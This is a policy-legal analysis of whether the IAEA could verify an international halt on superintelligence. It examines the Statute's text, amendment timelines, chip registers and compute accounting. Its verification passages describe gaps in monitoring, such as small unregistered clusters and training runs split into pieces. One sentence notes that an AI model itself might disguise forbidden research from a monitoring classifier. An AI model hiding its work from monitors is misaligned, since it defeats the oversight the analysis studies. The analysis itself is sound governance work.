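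Of the agency's functions listed in Article III, the safeguards clause, III.A.5, is the most open to a wide reading. It covers nuclear supplies that come from the agency or are under its supervision. It also lets the agency apply safeguards, at the parties' request, to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" or, at a state's request, to "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy".

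A lawyer arguing for the IAEA would start with the Statute's grammar, in which the words "in the field of atomic energy" seem to limit only what a single state can request. No such limit follows "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". A halt treaty is a multilateral arrangement, so its parties could ask the IAEA to safeguard it. Article XII, which sets out the inspectors' rights, also applies to any "other arrangement" for which the parties request safeguards. It lets the agency examine "specialized equipment and facilities, including nuclear reactors", which suggests that some of the facilities may not be reactors.

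This reading is too broad, because it would let the parties to any treaty, even one on fishing, ask the IAEA to verify it. It would also be strange for the drafters to limit the agency to atomic energy when one state makes a request but set no limit when two do. The first half of the same clause uses "safeguards" to mean measures that keep nuclear supplies out of military use, and the word has the same meaning in the second half. Article XII gives inspectors access as necessary to account for uranium, plutonium and similar materials, which a data centre does not contain.

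The Statute's objective does not fit a halt either. Its safeguards are meant to detect military use, whereas a halt would forbid superintelligence for any purpose, including medical research. Article XII also lets inspectors check other conditions a state has accepted in its agreement with the agency, so negotiators could add a ban on civilian training runs. But that would use a clause about conditions to introduce a prohibition unrelated to the agency's objectives.

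Article III.B.1 requires the agency, in carrying out its functions, to follow UN policies that promote "safeguarded worldwide disarmament" and any international agreements that result from them. If the General Assembly treated a halt as a disarmament measure, supporters of an IAEA role could argue that the agency had a duty to help. But the clause governs how the agency carries out its functions, which are listed in Article III.A. The IAEA could therefore conform to a disarmament treaty without being the body that verifies it.

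Hardly any lawyer would defend using the definitions in Article XX to bring AI chips under safeguards. Safeguards cover "source material", which the article defines as uranium and thorium in various forms, and also "such other material as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine". Read literally, that phrase would let the Board declare AI chips to be source material by a simple majority. But a general phrase at the end of a list normally covers only things of the same kind as those listed, and chips are not used to make nuclear fuel. The article's definition of "special fissionable materials" lets the Board add only "other fissionable material".

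Article XX doesn't define "atomic energy", but running a data centre on nuclear power wouldn't bring its computation within the IAEA's field, any more than buying nuclear electricity brings in the contents of a steel mill. A reactor beside the data centre would be within that field, but a developer who wanted to avoid inspection could switch to gas. Some data centres may still run on nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International reports that an IAEA symposium discussed how it could meet the electricity demand of AI data centres, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in 2025 that the agency could help bring the two industries together.

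Of these arguments, only the one based on the phrase "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" has much force, and it requires reading those five words in isolation from the rest of the Statute. It might be enough if every member wanted it to be. If one member objected, the dispute would be about how broadly an international organization can interpret its founding treaty.

### Implied powers and the principle of speciality

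The leading case concerns the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1993 its assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court declined to answer because the question fell outside the WHO's activities.

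A state has general competence, which means it can take up any subject. An international organization has only the powers that states give it, and the limits of those powers depend on the common interests those states want it to promote. Lawyers call this the "principle of speciality".

An organization may also have powers that its treaty does not state. The judges repeated a test from a 1949 opinion on the United Nations, under which an organization has such powers if the treaty confers them "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". It is not enough that a power would be useful or that nobody else is well placed to exercise it.

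The WHO failed this test too, even though its constitution allowed it to deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health and to take preventive measures to protect people. It did not need to know whether a bomb was lawful to do its job, because a burn victim needs the same treatment either way. The WHO could also cite a clause authorizing it "to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", but that did not help. Article III of the IAEA's Statute has no clause as broad.

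The same reasoning applies to AI with little change. The IAEA can address the effects of AI on nuclear safety, just as the WHO can address the effects of bombs on health. If an AI system attacked the controls of a nuclear power plant, the agency could help the operator protect the plant, and its help would be the same whether or not the system's developer had obeyed a training limit. The agency therefore does not need to police the limit to carry out its duties.

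The agency's present work on AI stays within that limit. It has started a research project on computer security for AI in nuclear facilities, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. Its safeguards department also uses AI to analyse the data it collects on nuclear activity, as the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* describes, but the department does not inspect AI itself. Its authority to use AI this way comes from safeguards agreements that require it to take account of technological developments.

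One objection to the comparison with the WHO is that the IAEA is much closer to arms control. The 1996 opinion rests partly on the division of labour within the UN system, which leaves disarmament to the United Nations rather than to specialized agencies such as the WHO. The IAEA is not a specialized agency in that sense. It reports to the General Assembly and, when necessary, to the Security Council, and its Statute mentions disarmament. These differences would weaken an objection that the IAEA should stay out of security matters altogether, but the agency's purpose would still be atomic energy.

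The other reply relies on practice. Judges interpret a founding treaty partly by what the organization has done under it, if that practice shows that the members agree on the treaty's meaning. IAEA members could therefore begin AI work by consensus, continue it for some years, and so settle the question themselves. But the International Court of Justice set a high standard for such practice. The WHO's assembly had adopted its request to the Court by the required majority but "not without opposition", and the judges held that the resolution could not by itself establish a practice on which the members agreed. They added that following the correct voting procedure does not make a decision valid if it exceeds the organization's powers. A majority vote by the IAEA's Board to inspect data centres could therefore leave the legal position unchanged.

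Members might want the International Court of Justice to rule in advance on whether the Statute covers AI. Article XVII allows the Board or the General Conference to request an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's authorization, but only on a legal question "within the scope of the Agency's activities". The WHO's request for an opinion failed on nearly the same condition. The Court also held that the WHO could not ask about the meaning of its own constitution in relation to matters outside its functions. If the Court found that AI was outside the IAEA's functions, it might refuse to answer a question about AI, but members would still learn from the refusal that the Statute doesn't cover it.

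### How far the agency has grown without amendment

Supporters can respond that the IAEA does much that its founders did not foresee. None of the additions below required changing its functions in the Statute.

| Work | Source of authority | Connection with nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | Article III.A.5, the NPT and an agreement with each state | Inspectors check nuclear material |
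| Additional Protocol | A further agreement that each state may sign | Inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity |
| Nuclear security | Separate conventions, with states still responsible | States protect nuclear material and facilities |
| Plastic pollution | The objective of spreading the benefits of atomic energy | Scientists use nuclear techniques |
| Verification of a halt on AI | None yet | None |

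The NPT was the largest addition to the IAEA's work and the easiest to justify. It greatly increased the amount of inspection without changing its subject, and Article III.A.5 of the Statute already provided for safeguards at the request of the parties to a multilateral arrangement.

The Additional Protocol is better evidence for a flexible reading. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme, the agency moved from checking declared material towards assessing a state's nuclear capabilities as a whole. Khoo, in a prize essay for the Middle Temple, a London barristers' association, notes that this went ahead despite disagreement about its legality. So the IAEA can act on a contested mandate, at least for a while. But the disagreement was about how far inspectors could go in looking for nuclear activity, and a state with doubts could decline to sign the protocol.

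States kept the main responsibility for nuclear security, which means protection against theft and sabotage. The Statute requires the agency to guard materials in its own possession and contains little else on the subject. States filled the gap with other treaties, above all the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. *AI Nuclear Security and the International Legal Framework* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, calls the convention a centrepiece of the legal framework. VCDNP also stresses that nuclear security remains solely a national responsibility. If a halt on superintelligence worked the same way, the United States and China would be left to police themselves.

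The IAEA's work on plastic comes closest to leaving the nuclear field. Through NUTEC Plastics, the agency helps countries monitor and reduce plastic pollution, and it says about 100 countries have expressed interest. The work fits Article II because the scientists use nuclear techniques, and the article's purpose is to help countries benefit from those techniques. The agency's food and cancer programmes have the same justification.

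The IAEA has taken on new work where either the subject or the method was nuclear. In AI verification, neither would be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals that researchers and campaigners had made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Enforcing a threshold means finding out how much compute a developer has used and, in many of the proposals, testing the finished model. Scholefield and colleagues would give the oversight to a network of national AI safety institutes, which already test models.

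### Amending the Statute

States could remove the doubt by amending the Statute. A short amendment might do, with one sentence in Article II to add the new objective, one in Article III to authorize the work, and a paragraph in Article XII to give inspectors access to data centres. The procedure is in Article XVIII:

1. Any member may propose an amendment. The Director General sends the text to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it.
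2. The Board of Governors submits its observations. It has no veto.
3. The General Conference approves the amendment by two-thirds of the members present and voting.
4. Two-thirds of *all* members accept it, each through its own constitutional process, and deposit their acceptances with the US government, which keeps the Statute's official records.
5. The amendment comes into force for every member, including those that opposed or ignored it.
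6. A member that is unwilling to accept the amendment may withdraw from the agency by written notice.

An amendment to the Statute is harder to bring into force than to get through the General Conference. With 181 members, 91 make a quorum at the conference, so in theory 61 votes could approve an amendment if nobody else came. Acceptance requires 121 governments to act, many of them with a parliamentary vote. Abstaining at the conference helps an amendment pass because it reduces the number of members voting, but a government that does nothing afterwards has the same effect as one that refuses, so 61 inactive governments can block an amendment indefinitely.

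Amending the Statute would not get inspectors into the United States or China unless those countries joined the halt. An amendment binds every member, so 121 other states could extend the agency's powers over the two countries' objections, but this would only permit the agency to verify a halt. A state's duty to admit inspectors comes from the agreement it signs, and Article III.D requires the agency to respect states' sovereign rights, subject to the Statute and those agreements.

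The right to withdraw also puts the agency's nuclear work at risk. A government that strongly objected to AI inspection could leave the IAEA, taking its vote and its contributions with it. Its nuclear safeguards agreement is a separate treaty and need not lapse, but the agency would have lost a member over a new task unrelated to reactors.

#### What US law adds

US law could lead to such a departure by the United States. Section 2026 of Title 22 of the US Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Termination of Authority and Participation in Agency*, applies if the IAEA adopts an amendment under Article XVIII and the Senate, by formal vote, refuses consent. Once the Senate notifies the president, the government loses its legal authority to take part in the agency, except to pay its debts and close down American participation in an orderly way.

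Only a formal refusal has this effect. The United States has accepted neither of the two pending amendments, but nothing has happened because the Senate has not voted them down. Consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can defeat one. The law isn't explicit about whether a vote of 60 in favour and 40 against would count as a refusal, but it probably would. It is also unclear whether an amendment counts as "adopted" when the General Conference approves it or only after two-thirds of the members have accepted it.

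A president who supported a halt would therefore take a considerable risk by sending the Senate an AI amendment. If the Senate rejected it, the United States might have to leave the IAEA, which inspects Iran. A treaty creating a dedicated agency would not carry that risk, because rejecting it would not affect American membership of the IAEA. The president could also avoid the risk by never asking for a vote on the amendment, which could still come into force if 121 other members accepted it. But a halt would need active American support.

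### How long an amendment takes

The best-known attempt to amend the Statute is discouraging. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to Article VI that would enlarge the Board of Governors from 35 members to 43. By June 2025, 68 states had accepted it and 120 were needed, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* has since added Niger (December 2025) and Senegal (April 2026), bringing the total to 70, the newest count available. The United States, Russia and China have not accepted the amendment.

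The number of acceptances required has since changed with the IAEA's membership. The IAEA (2025) had 180 members in September 2025 and was about to gain another. In a treaty list generated on 28 November 2026, the IAEA (2026) treats the Maldives as a member. Two-thirds of 181, rounded up, is 121, so the amendment needs 51 more acceptances.

Seventy acceptances in about 26 and a half years is an average of 2.6 a year. At that rate the remaining 51 would take another 19 years, until about 2045. But the average conceals a steep decline, which the dates in the Dutch list make it possible to calculate:

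| Period | Acceptances | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2004 | 41 | 7.8 |
| January 2005 to December 2014 | 19 | 1.9 |
| January 2015 to April 2026 | 10 | 0.9 |

Most of the governments that cared about the amendment accepted it in the first few years. At the pace since 2015, the rest would take nearly 58 years, until about 2084. (The last few years have been somewhat better, with seven acceptances since the start of 2023, which would bring the date forward to about 2050.)

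Even 121 acceptances may not be enough, since the IAEA's legal office calls them only "a first step". The amendment would add seats for regional groups, but 17 member countries did not belong to one, according to the Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). The article also reported that the General Conference had again called on members to ratify promptly.

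Neglect seems to explain the delay at least as much as politics does, though enlarging a board does reduce the weight of its existing members. On the same day, the General Conference approved a second amendment, which is also still pending. It would only let the agency budget for two years at a time instead of one, as the IAEA explains. Few governments can have strong feelings about that, yet the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists just 62 acceptances, the latest from Namibia in November 2023.

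The IAEA's *Statute* records three earlier amendments that came into force, in January 1963, June 1973 and December 1989. The first took at most five and a half years, because the Statute itself was no older than that. The second took about three years after the General Conference approved it in 1970, and eleven states deposited their acceptances in the last four months, according to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1990) shows that the third took five years and three months from its approval in September 1984.

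Three to five years is therefore a fairer estimate for an amendment that governments want, though it comes from a time when the agency had far fewer members. An AI amendment might move at that speed or faster if governments were frightened enough to sign a halt, since a parliament could approve the halt treaty and the amendment together. States with no large data centres and no part in the negotiations would be slower, and the amendment would need approval from many of them. Its content would also be unprecedented, because all three successful amendments changed Article VI, on the composition of the Board, and members have never amended the agency's objectives or functions.

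An amendment to the Statute would be the wrong place for technical limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal that the parties to a treaty review its compute threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler's argument that regulators should revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A threshold written into the Statute would be out of date before the amendment took effect. The Statute could instead authorize the IAEA to verify AI agreements in general and leave the figures to those agreements.

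### A separate treaty that names the IAEA

Supporters of the IAEA may hope to avoid amending its Statute by putting the halt in a separate treaty that names the agency as verifier. The NPT gave the IAEA a verification role in this way, without any change to the Statute.

The NPT is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it obliged states to accept safeguards but did not give the IAEA the power to apply them. The agency already had that power under Article III.A.5 of its Statute. A halt treaty would create a similar obligation for data centres, but its parties could not give the IAEA the power to inspect them merely by agreeing among themselves, because the agency also belongs to states that might stay outside the halt. IAEA inspection would therefore still depend on whether the Statute's phrase "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" covers an arrangement about AI.

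A treaty between states can offer the IAEA a task, but the agency's Board must also accept it and approve the agreements under which inspectors would work. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority. Article VI requires it to act in accordance with the Statute, and Article III.D sets the same condition for any agreement the agency concludes with a state. The Board could interpret Article III.A.5 itself, and if no member challenged its interpretation, the work could begin.

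Each party would then need an agreement with the agency that is more detailed than a nuclear one. The Statute already gives inspectors a right of access to nuclear material and the people who handle it. For AI, negotiators would have to write every term from scratch, including which buildings inspectors may enter, which records they may copy and what counts as a violation.

The Statute also lacks penalties suited to AI violations. Under Article XII.C, the Board calls on a state to correct its non-compliance and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. In a June 2026 resolution, the Board recalled that Iran's failures amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement "in the context of Article XII.C" (IAEA, 2026). The Board could likewise find a state in non-compliance with an AI agreement, if one existed. But the article's material penalties are suspending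 nuclear assistance and asking for the return of nuclear supplies. Neither would matter to a state training a forbidden model, so the halt treaty would have to provide its own penalties.

Costs would also have to be settled. Under Article XIV, all members share the cost of safeguards on multilateral arrangements, minus whatever the agency can recover under its agreements. Unless the parties to the halt agreed to pay, members outside it would help finance inspections they had never asked for. The budget also needs a two-thirds majority in both the Board and the General Conference.

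Because states would consent to inspection, the treaty route is stronger than the Statute's text alone suggests. A state that had signed both a halt naming the IAEA and an inspection agreement with the agency could hardly claim, once inspectors found something, that the agency had no authority to inspect its data centres. A challenge would more probably come from an IAEA member that had not joined the halt. Under Article XVII, a dispute about the Statute that negotiation fails to settle goes to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another method. The treaty route is therefore fairly safe if nearly all IAEA members support it, but a determined minority could put it in doubt.

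Cautious negotiators might combine the two methods, using a treaty to start the inspections and a later amendment to settle their legal basis. In the years between, that basis would remain contested. If the treaty instead made inspectors wait for the amendment, the halt would have no verifier until 121 states had accepted the amendment.

A treaty founding a dedicated agency could set its own, lower ratification threshold. The IAEA's Statute needed only 18 ratifications, including three from a list of five important states, and came into force nine months after its approval.

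## What nuclear inspectors measure and what AI inspectors would measure

Even with clear legal authority, the IAEA would need staff who could verify a halt. Its inspectors are expert at establishing how much uranium and plutonium a country holds and whether any is missing. An agency verifying a halt would have a similar task with AI chips, which are also valuable and kept in guarded buildings. But it would also have to find out what the chips had been computing, and nuclear experience would help much less with that.

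### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear material accountancy, the core of safeguards, works much like a shop's stocktake. Each site has one or more material balance areas, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. At set intervals the operator counts and measures all the nuclear material in a zone and sends the IAEA a physical inventory listing. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the listing must give the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and any changes since the last report.

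Inspectors then check the listing against the material itself. They count and identify items, weigh a selection of containers, and use radiation detectors to confirm that a can labelled plutonium contains plutonium. Some samples go to a laboratory for more exact analysis. Analysts combine the results in a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

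A hypothetical plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left, but inspectors find 507 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but the gap could also come from imprecise instruments or plutonium stuck inside pipes. If the standard error of the whole balance is 2 kg, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 kg or more about one year in fifteen. If the standard error is 0.5 kg, chance is not a believable explanation.

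Remeasuring everything at each visit would take too long, so inspectors close containers with seals that reveal tampering and aim cameras at the routes by which material could leave. While a seal is intact, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA's count of this equipment: more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals.

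Accountancy covers only the material that a state has declared. To look for undeclared material, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify the isotopes in particles too small to see. If a state has declared only low-enriched reactor fuel at a plant, it must explain any particles of highly enriched uranium found there, even if the operator has since removed the equipment.

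### Eight kilograms

Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 125 kg enriched to 20%. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

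Physics makes such a rule possible. A skilled designer may be able to build a bomb with less than a significant quantity, but every bomb needs some fissile material, and making it takes large and unusual plants. Uranium and plutonium also give off radiation at characteristic energies, which a detector can recognize through a container wall. Apart from slow radioactive decay, which analysts can calculate, 7 kg of plutonium in a sealed can will still be 7 kg next year.

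At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can't rely on accountancy alone at such a plant, so they depend more heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence.

### Where the chips are

To verify limits on AI development, it helps to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do, according to *Summary* (2026), a short guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to its earlier research. Verifying the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also mean checking whether anyone is continuing research that the treaty bans.

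The draft's register would cover every group of connected or co-located AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would report the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

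An IAEA accountant would find most of this familiar. Opening stock plus deliveries, minus transfers and certified destruction, should equal closing stock. It should even be easier than with plutonium, because chips are separate objects and nobody has to estimate how much of one is stuck in a pipe. The right comparison is with counting fuel assemblies at a reactor, where the unexplained difference should be exactly zero. (An inspector would still have to make sure that the object with the right serial number is a working chip and not an empty case.)

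Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16.

The agency's chances of finding a data centre depend on the site's size. Satellites can pick out one with more than 10,000 H100s by its footprint, electrical substation and waste heat. Scher and colleagues consider satellite images only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips, and below that they rely on sales records, interviews, informants and monitoring of the black market. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which they compare to the power use of sixteen American homes.

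Good methods already exist for checking a site that the agency knows about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established, though invasive, and video walkthroughs directed by an auditor as relatively established. It also describes a novel, non-invasive method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 100 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. The inspector has to be sure that the reply comes from that particular chip.

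*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors can often accept gaps between visits because sealed plutonium can't be used until someone breaks the seal. Seals are less useful for chips, because a sealed rack can go on computing.

### What the chips are doing

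The draft treaty restricts training but permits inference, the running of existing AI models, and the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues therefore require continuous verification at every registered site and list the methods that the agency might use:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on the premises
- measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic
- security mechanisms in the chips themselves
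- the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing
- rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the declarations are true

An earlier draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same list. The MIRI version adds a power to switch chips off remotely. (A note to the earlier draft refers to limiting what "the IAEA" can see, which is probably a slip for the proposed new agency.) In both drafts, if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and the agency must verify that they stay off.

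Cameras and electricity meters can show only that chips are busy. Network traffic is more informative. With 2025 algorithms, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so an agency could require slow cables that allow only inference. This would work until somebody invented a way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft also bans research into such methods.

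Rerunning declared work would be a stronger check. Suppose an operator declares that a group of chips spent Tuesday running a particular program on particular data. The agency repeats a sample of that work on its own machines and compares the results. A match shows that the sampled declaration was true, but the operator could have left another job undeclared, so inspectors also need an independent record of everything the cluster did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. The proposal suits rivals who would not trust each other's hardware, but it is still a research method, and inspectors would then have to determine from the evidence whether the operator had complied.

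Security mechanisms inside chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a state secretly trying to defeat them. Weaker versions might be ready in months. Getting the mechanisms into chips would then take perhaps another one to two years if the agency could retrofit existing ones. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also want to stop large training runs by controlling hardware, and they too concede that hardware modifications are among the mechanisms not yet ready for use.

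Inspectors who look closely enough to recognize a forbidden training run may also learn how a company builds its products or what a military is working on. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Its main report on the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing such secrets. Until those tools work, the draft treaty has inspectors read training code and data under supervision and forbids them to take storage devices away. Nuclear inspectors must also protect commercial secrets, but weighing a can of plutonium reveals much less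 than reading the source code of a leading AI model.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The draft's numbers can illustrate how counting chips differs from verifying what they do. The draft requires registration only above 16 H100s, so a cluster of exactly 16 stays off the register. It also bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. How long would the unregistered cluster take to reach that limit?

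The calculation rests on these assumptions:

1. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the figure in the draft, and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers.
2. The developer uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half the chips' maximum speed, which brings each chip back to about 989 trillion operations a second.
3. The cluster works day and night without a breakdown, on a single model that fits in its memory.
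4. Each 8-bit operation counts in full. (The draft counts either the total operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.)

Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations a second. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days. Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years and call the assumptions about precision and speed realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would work at half the rate and the run would take four years.

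Two years is long enough to discourage most people. But the draft sets the limit lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty, including powerful ones anyone can already download. Sixteen unregistered chips would reach that limit in 73 days.

The same assumptions give the times for larger clusters. The last column shows the point by which Scher and colleagues aim to have clusters of each size registered.

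| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^23 FLOP (existing model) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (new model) | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 11.7 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 731 days | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, registration would come just before the cluster could finish a forbidden run on a new model. It would come too late for runs on existing models. A cluster of 100 chips could pass the lower limit for those runs in less than two weeks and remain unregistered until day 100. The draft's main text also gives states 120 days to locate every covered cluster, which seems to be in tension with the two-year search for the smallest clusters expected in its appendix.

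An inspector who visited the 16-chip cluster on the first day and again on the last would count 16 chips both times. To detect the violation, the inspector would have to know how long the chips had been training, and whether a series of short jobs had been one long training run, since a developer can save a half-trained model and resume. The inspector would also have to know which model the developer started from, because that changes the limit tenfold.

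Links with other sites also matter, because ten such clusters working together could train a forbidden new model in 73 days. The draft would treat them as one large cluster and require registration, but an inspector at any one site would find only 16 chips.

A small cluster gets closer to the limit on total computation every day it runs, whereas a 7 kg stock of plutonium stays below a significant quantity however long the owner keeps it.

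At the other end of the table, a registered data centre with 100,000 chips could break the ban in a few hours. Even a daily visit might miss it, so the draft requires continuous verification.

Inspectors could try to draw up a balance for computation, as they do for plutonium. They would estimate how much work the chips had done, subtract the work that the operator had declared and investigate the rest. In 90 days, on the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s perform about 7.7 × 10^26 operations. An error of 1% in the balance would be 7.7 × 10^24 operations, enough for seven forbidden training runs. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.13% of the computation. Inspectors face a milder form of this problem at the large plutonium plant, but a thief there still has to carry a radioactive metal past the detectors, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner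 can copy onto a storage drive.

The thresholds also lack the physical basis of the 8 kg figure. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and that their numbers should be treated as guesses. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. With the threefold yearly fall in compute needs, after two years the 16 chips could do in 81 days what had taken 731. Eventually home computers would matter too, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor those. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of the technical side of verification, leaves consumer graphics chips and general-purpose processors to later research.

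### Whether the research has stopped

To keep compute needs from falling further, the draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as designing better AI chips or developing ways to train AI outside monitored sites. Specialized work, such as developing software for medical diagnosis, could continue.

To verify this, Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. They think this may be feasible because, of an estimated 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading AI companies, they believe only a few hundred are critical. But they also cite some 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge. They admit that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

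*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers who use monitored clusters submit their training code to inspectors, who would look for methods they had not seen before. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Violators would have a reason to risk using such methods on monitored clusters, because those clusters would hold most of the world's computing power. Similarly, the draft treaty would allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list.

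The same study considers software that classifies what a chip is doing as permitted or forbidden, and finds two difficulties. Users, or an AI model itself, might disguise the work. And because running a finished model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they applied the classifier to virtually every relevant cluster. The second difficulty matters if AI models can do the forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable of that, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Anthropic has since said that its Claude models "lead" about a quarter of its own AI research and development, so monitoring may already have become harder.

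Nuclear inspectors can sometimes discover an abandoned programme from particles left on a wall. A better training algorithm leaves no such physical trace, and a researcher can keep it in a notebook. Inspectors could already use interviews and code reviews to look for one, but the halt agency would have less reliable evidence for this task than for any of its others.

### Krawec's map of 24 nuclear tools

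Krawec has made the most detailed attempt to connect the two kinds of inspection. She lists 24 verification tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses and looks for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and compute. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

Krawec sorts the IAEA's tools by three streams of information: what states report, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and everything else, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The agency compares the streams, and Krawec attributes much of its effectiveness to this overlap. If a state falsifies its report, inspectors' measurements or material published by a satellite company could expose it.

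She then judges the feasibility of each tool in four ways. Technical feasibility depends on how complex the tool would be to build. Institutional feasibility depends on whether it needs cooperation between countries or one party could develop it alone. Political feasibility depends on who would be willing and able to introduce it, and temporal feasibility depends on whether it could be introduced within about a year or would take much longer. Her article discusses three tools in detail and gives each an overall rating.

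Open-source monitoring gets a high rating. The IAEA's database gathers news, government publications, journal articles and social media posts twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and uses AI to rank their relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding each item by hand. Independent researchers could build a similar public database for AI without anyone's permission, covering new models, patents and hardware shipments.

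Krawec rates voluntary reporting as medium. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about uranium ore concentrate exports or shipping routes, and some report more often than required. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and she thinks they could also report audits and incidents, perhaps to head off legislation. But the method depends on the companies' goodwill, and a developer that was breaking a halt would be unlikely to report it.

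She gives her low rating to hardware inventories, the equivalent of the physical inventory listing. Companies would confidentially report every chip, server and piece of networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. She thinks the idea is sound but that no existing body has the power to demand the reports.

For a halt, these ratings should be nearly reversed, because Krawec rates what people could do soon without a treaty. Hardware inventories rate low because the necessary authority doesn't exist. A halt treaty would create that authority, and the whole system would depend on the inventory. Open-source monitoring would still help to spot a suspicious building or an unexplained purchase, but it could not establish what was happening inside the building.

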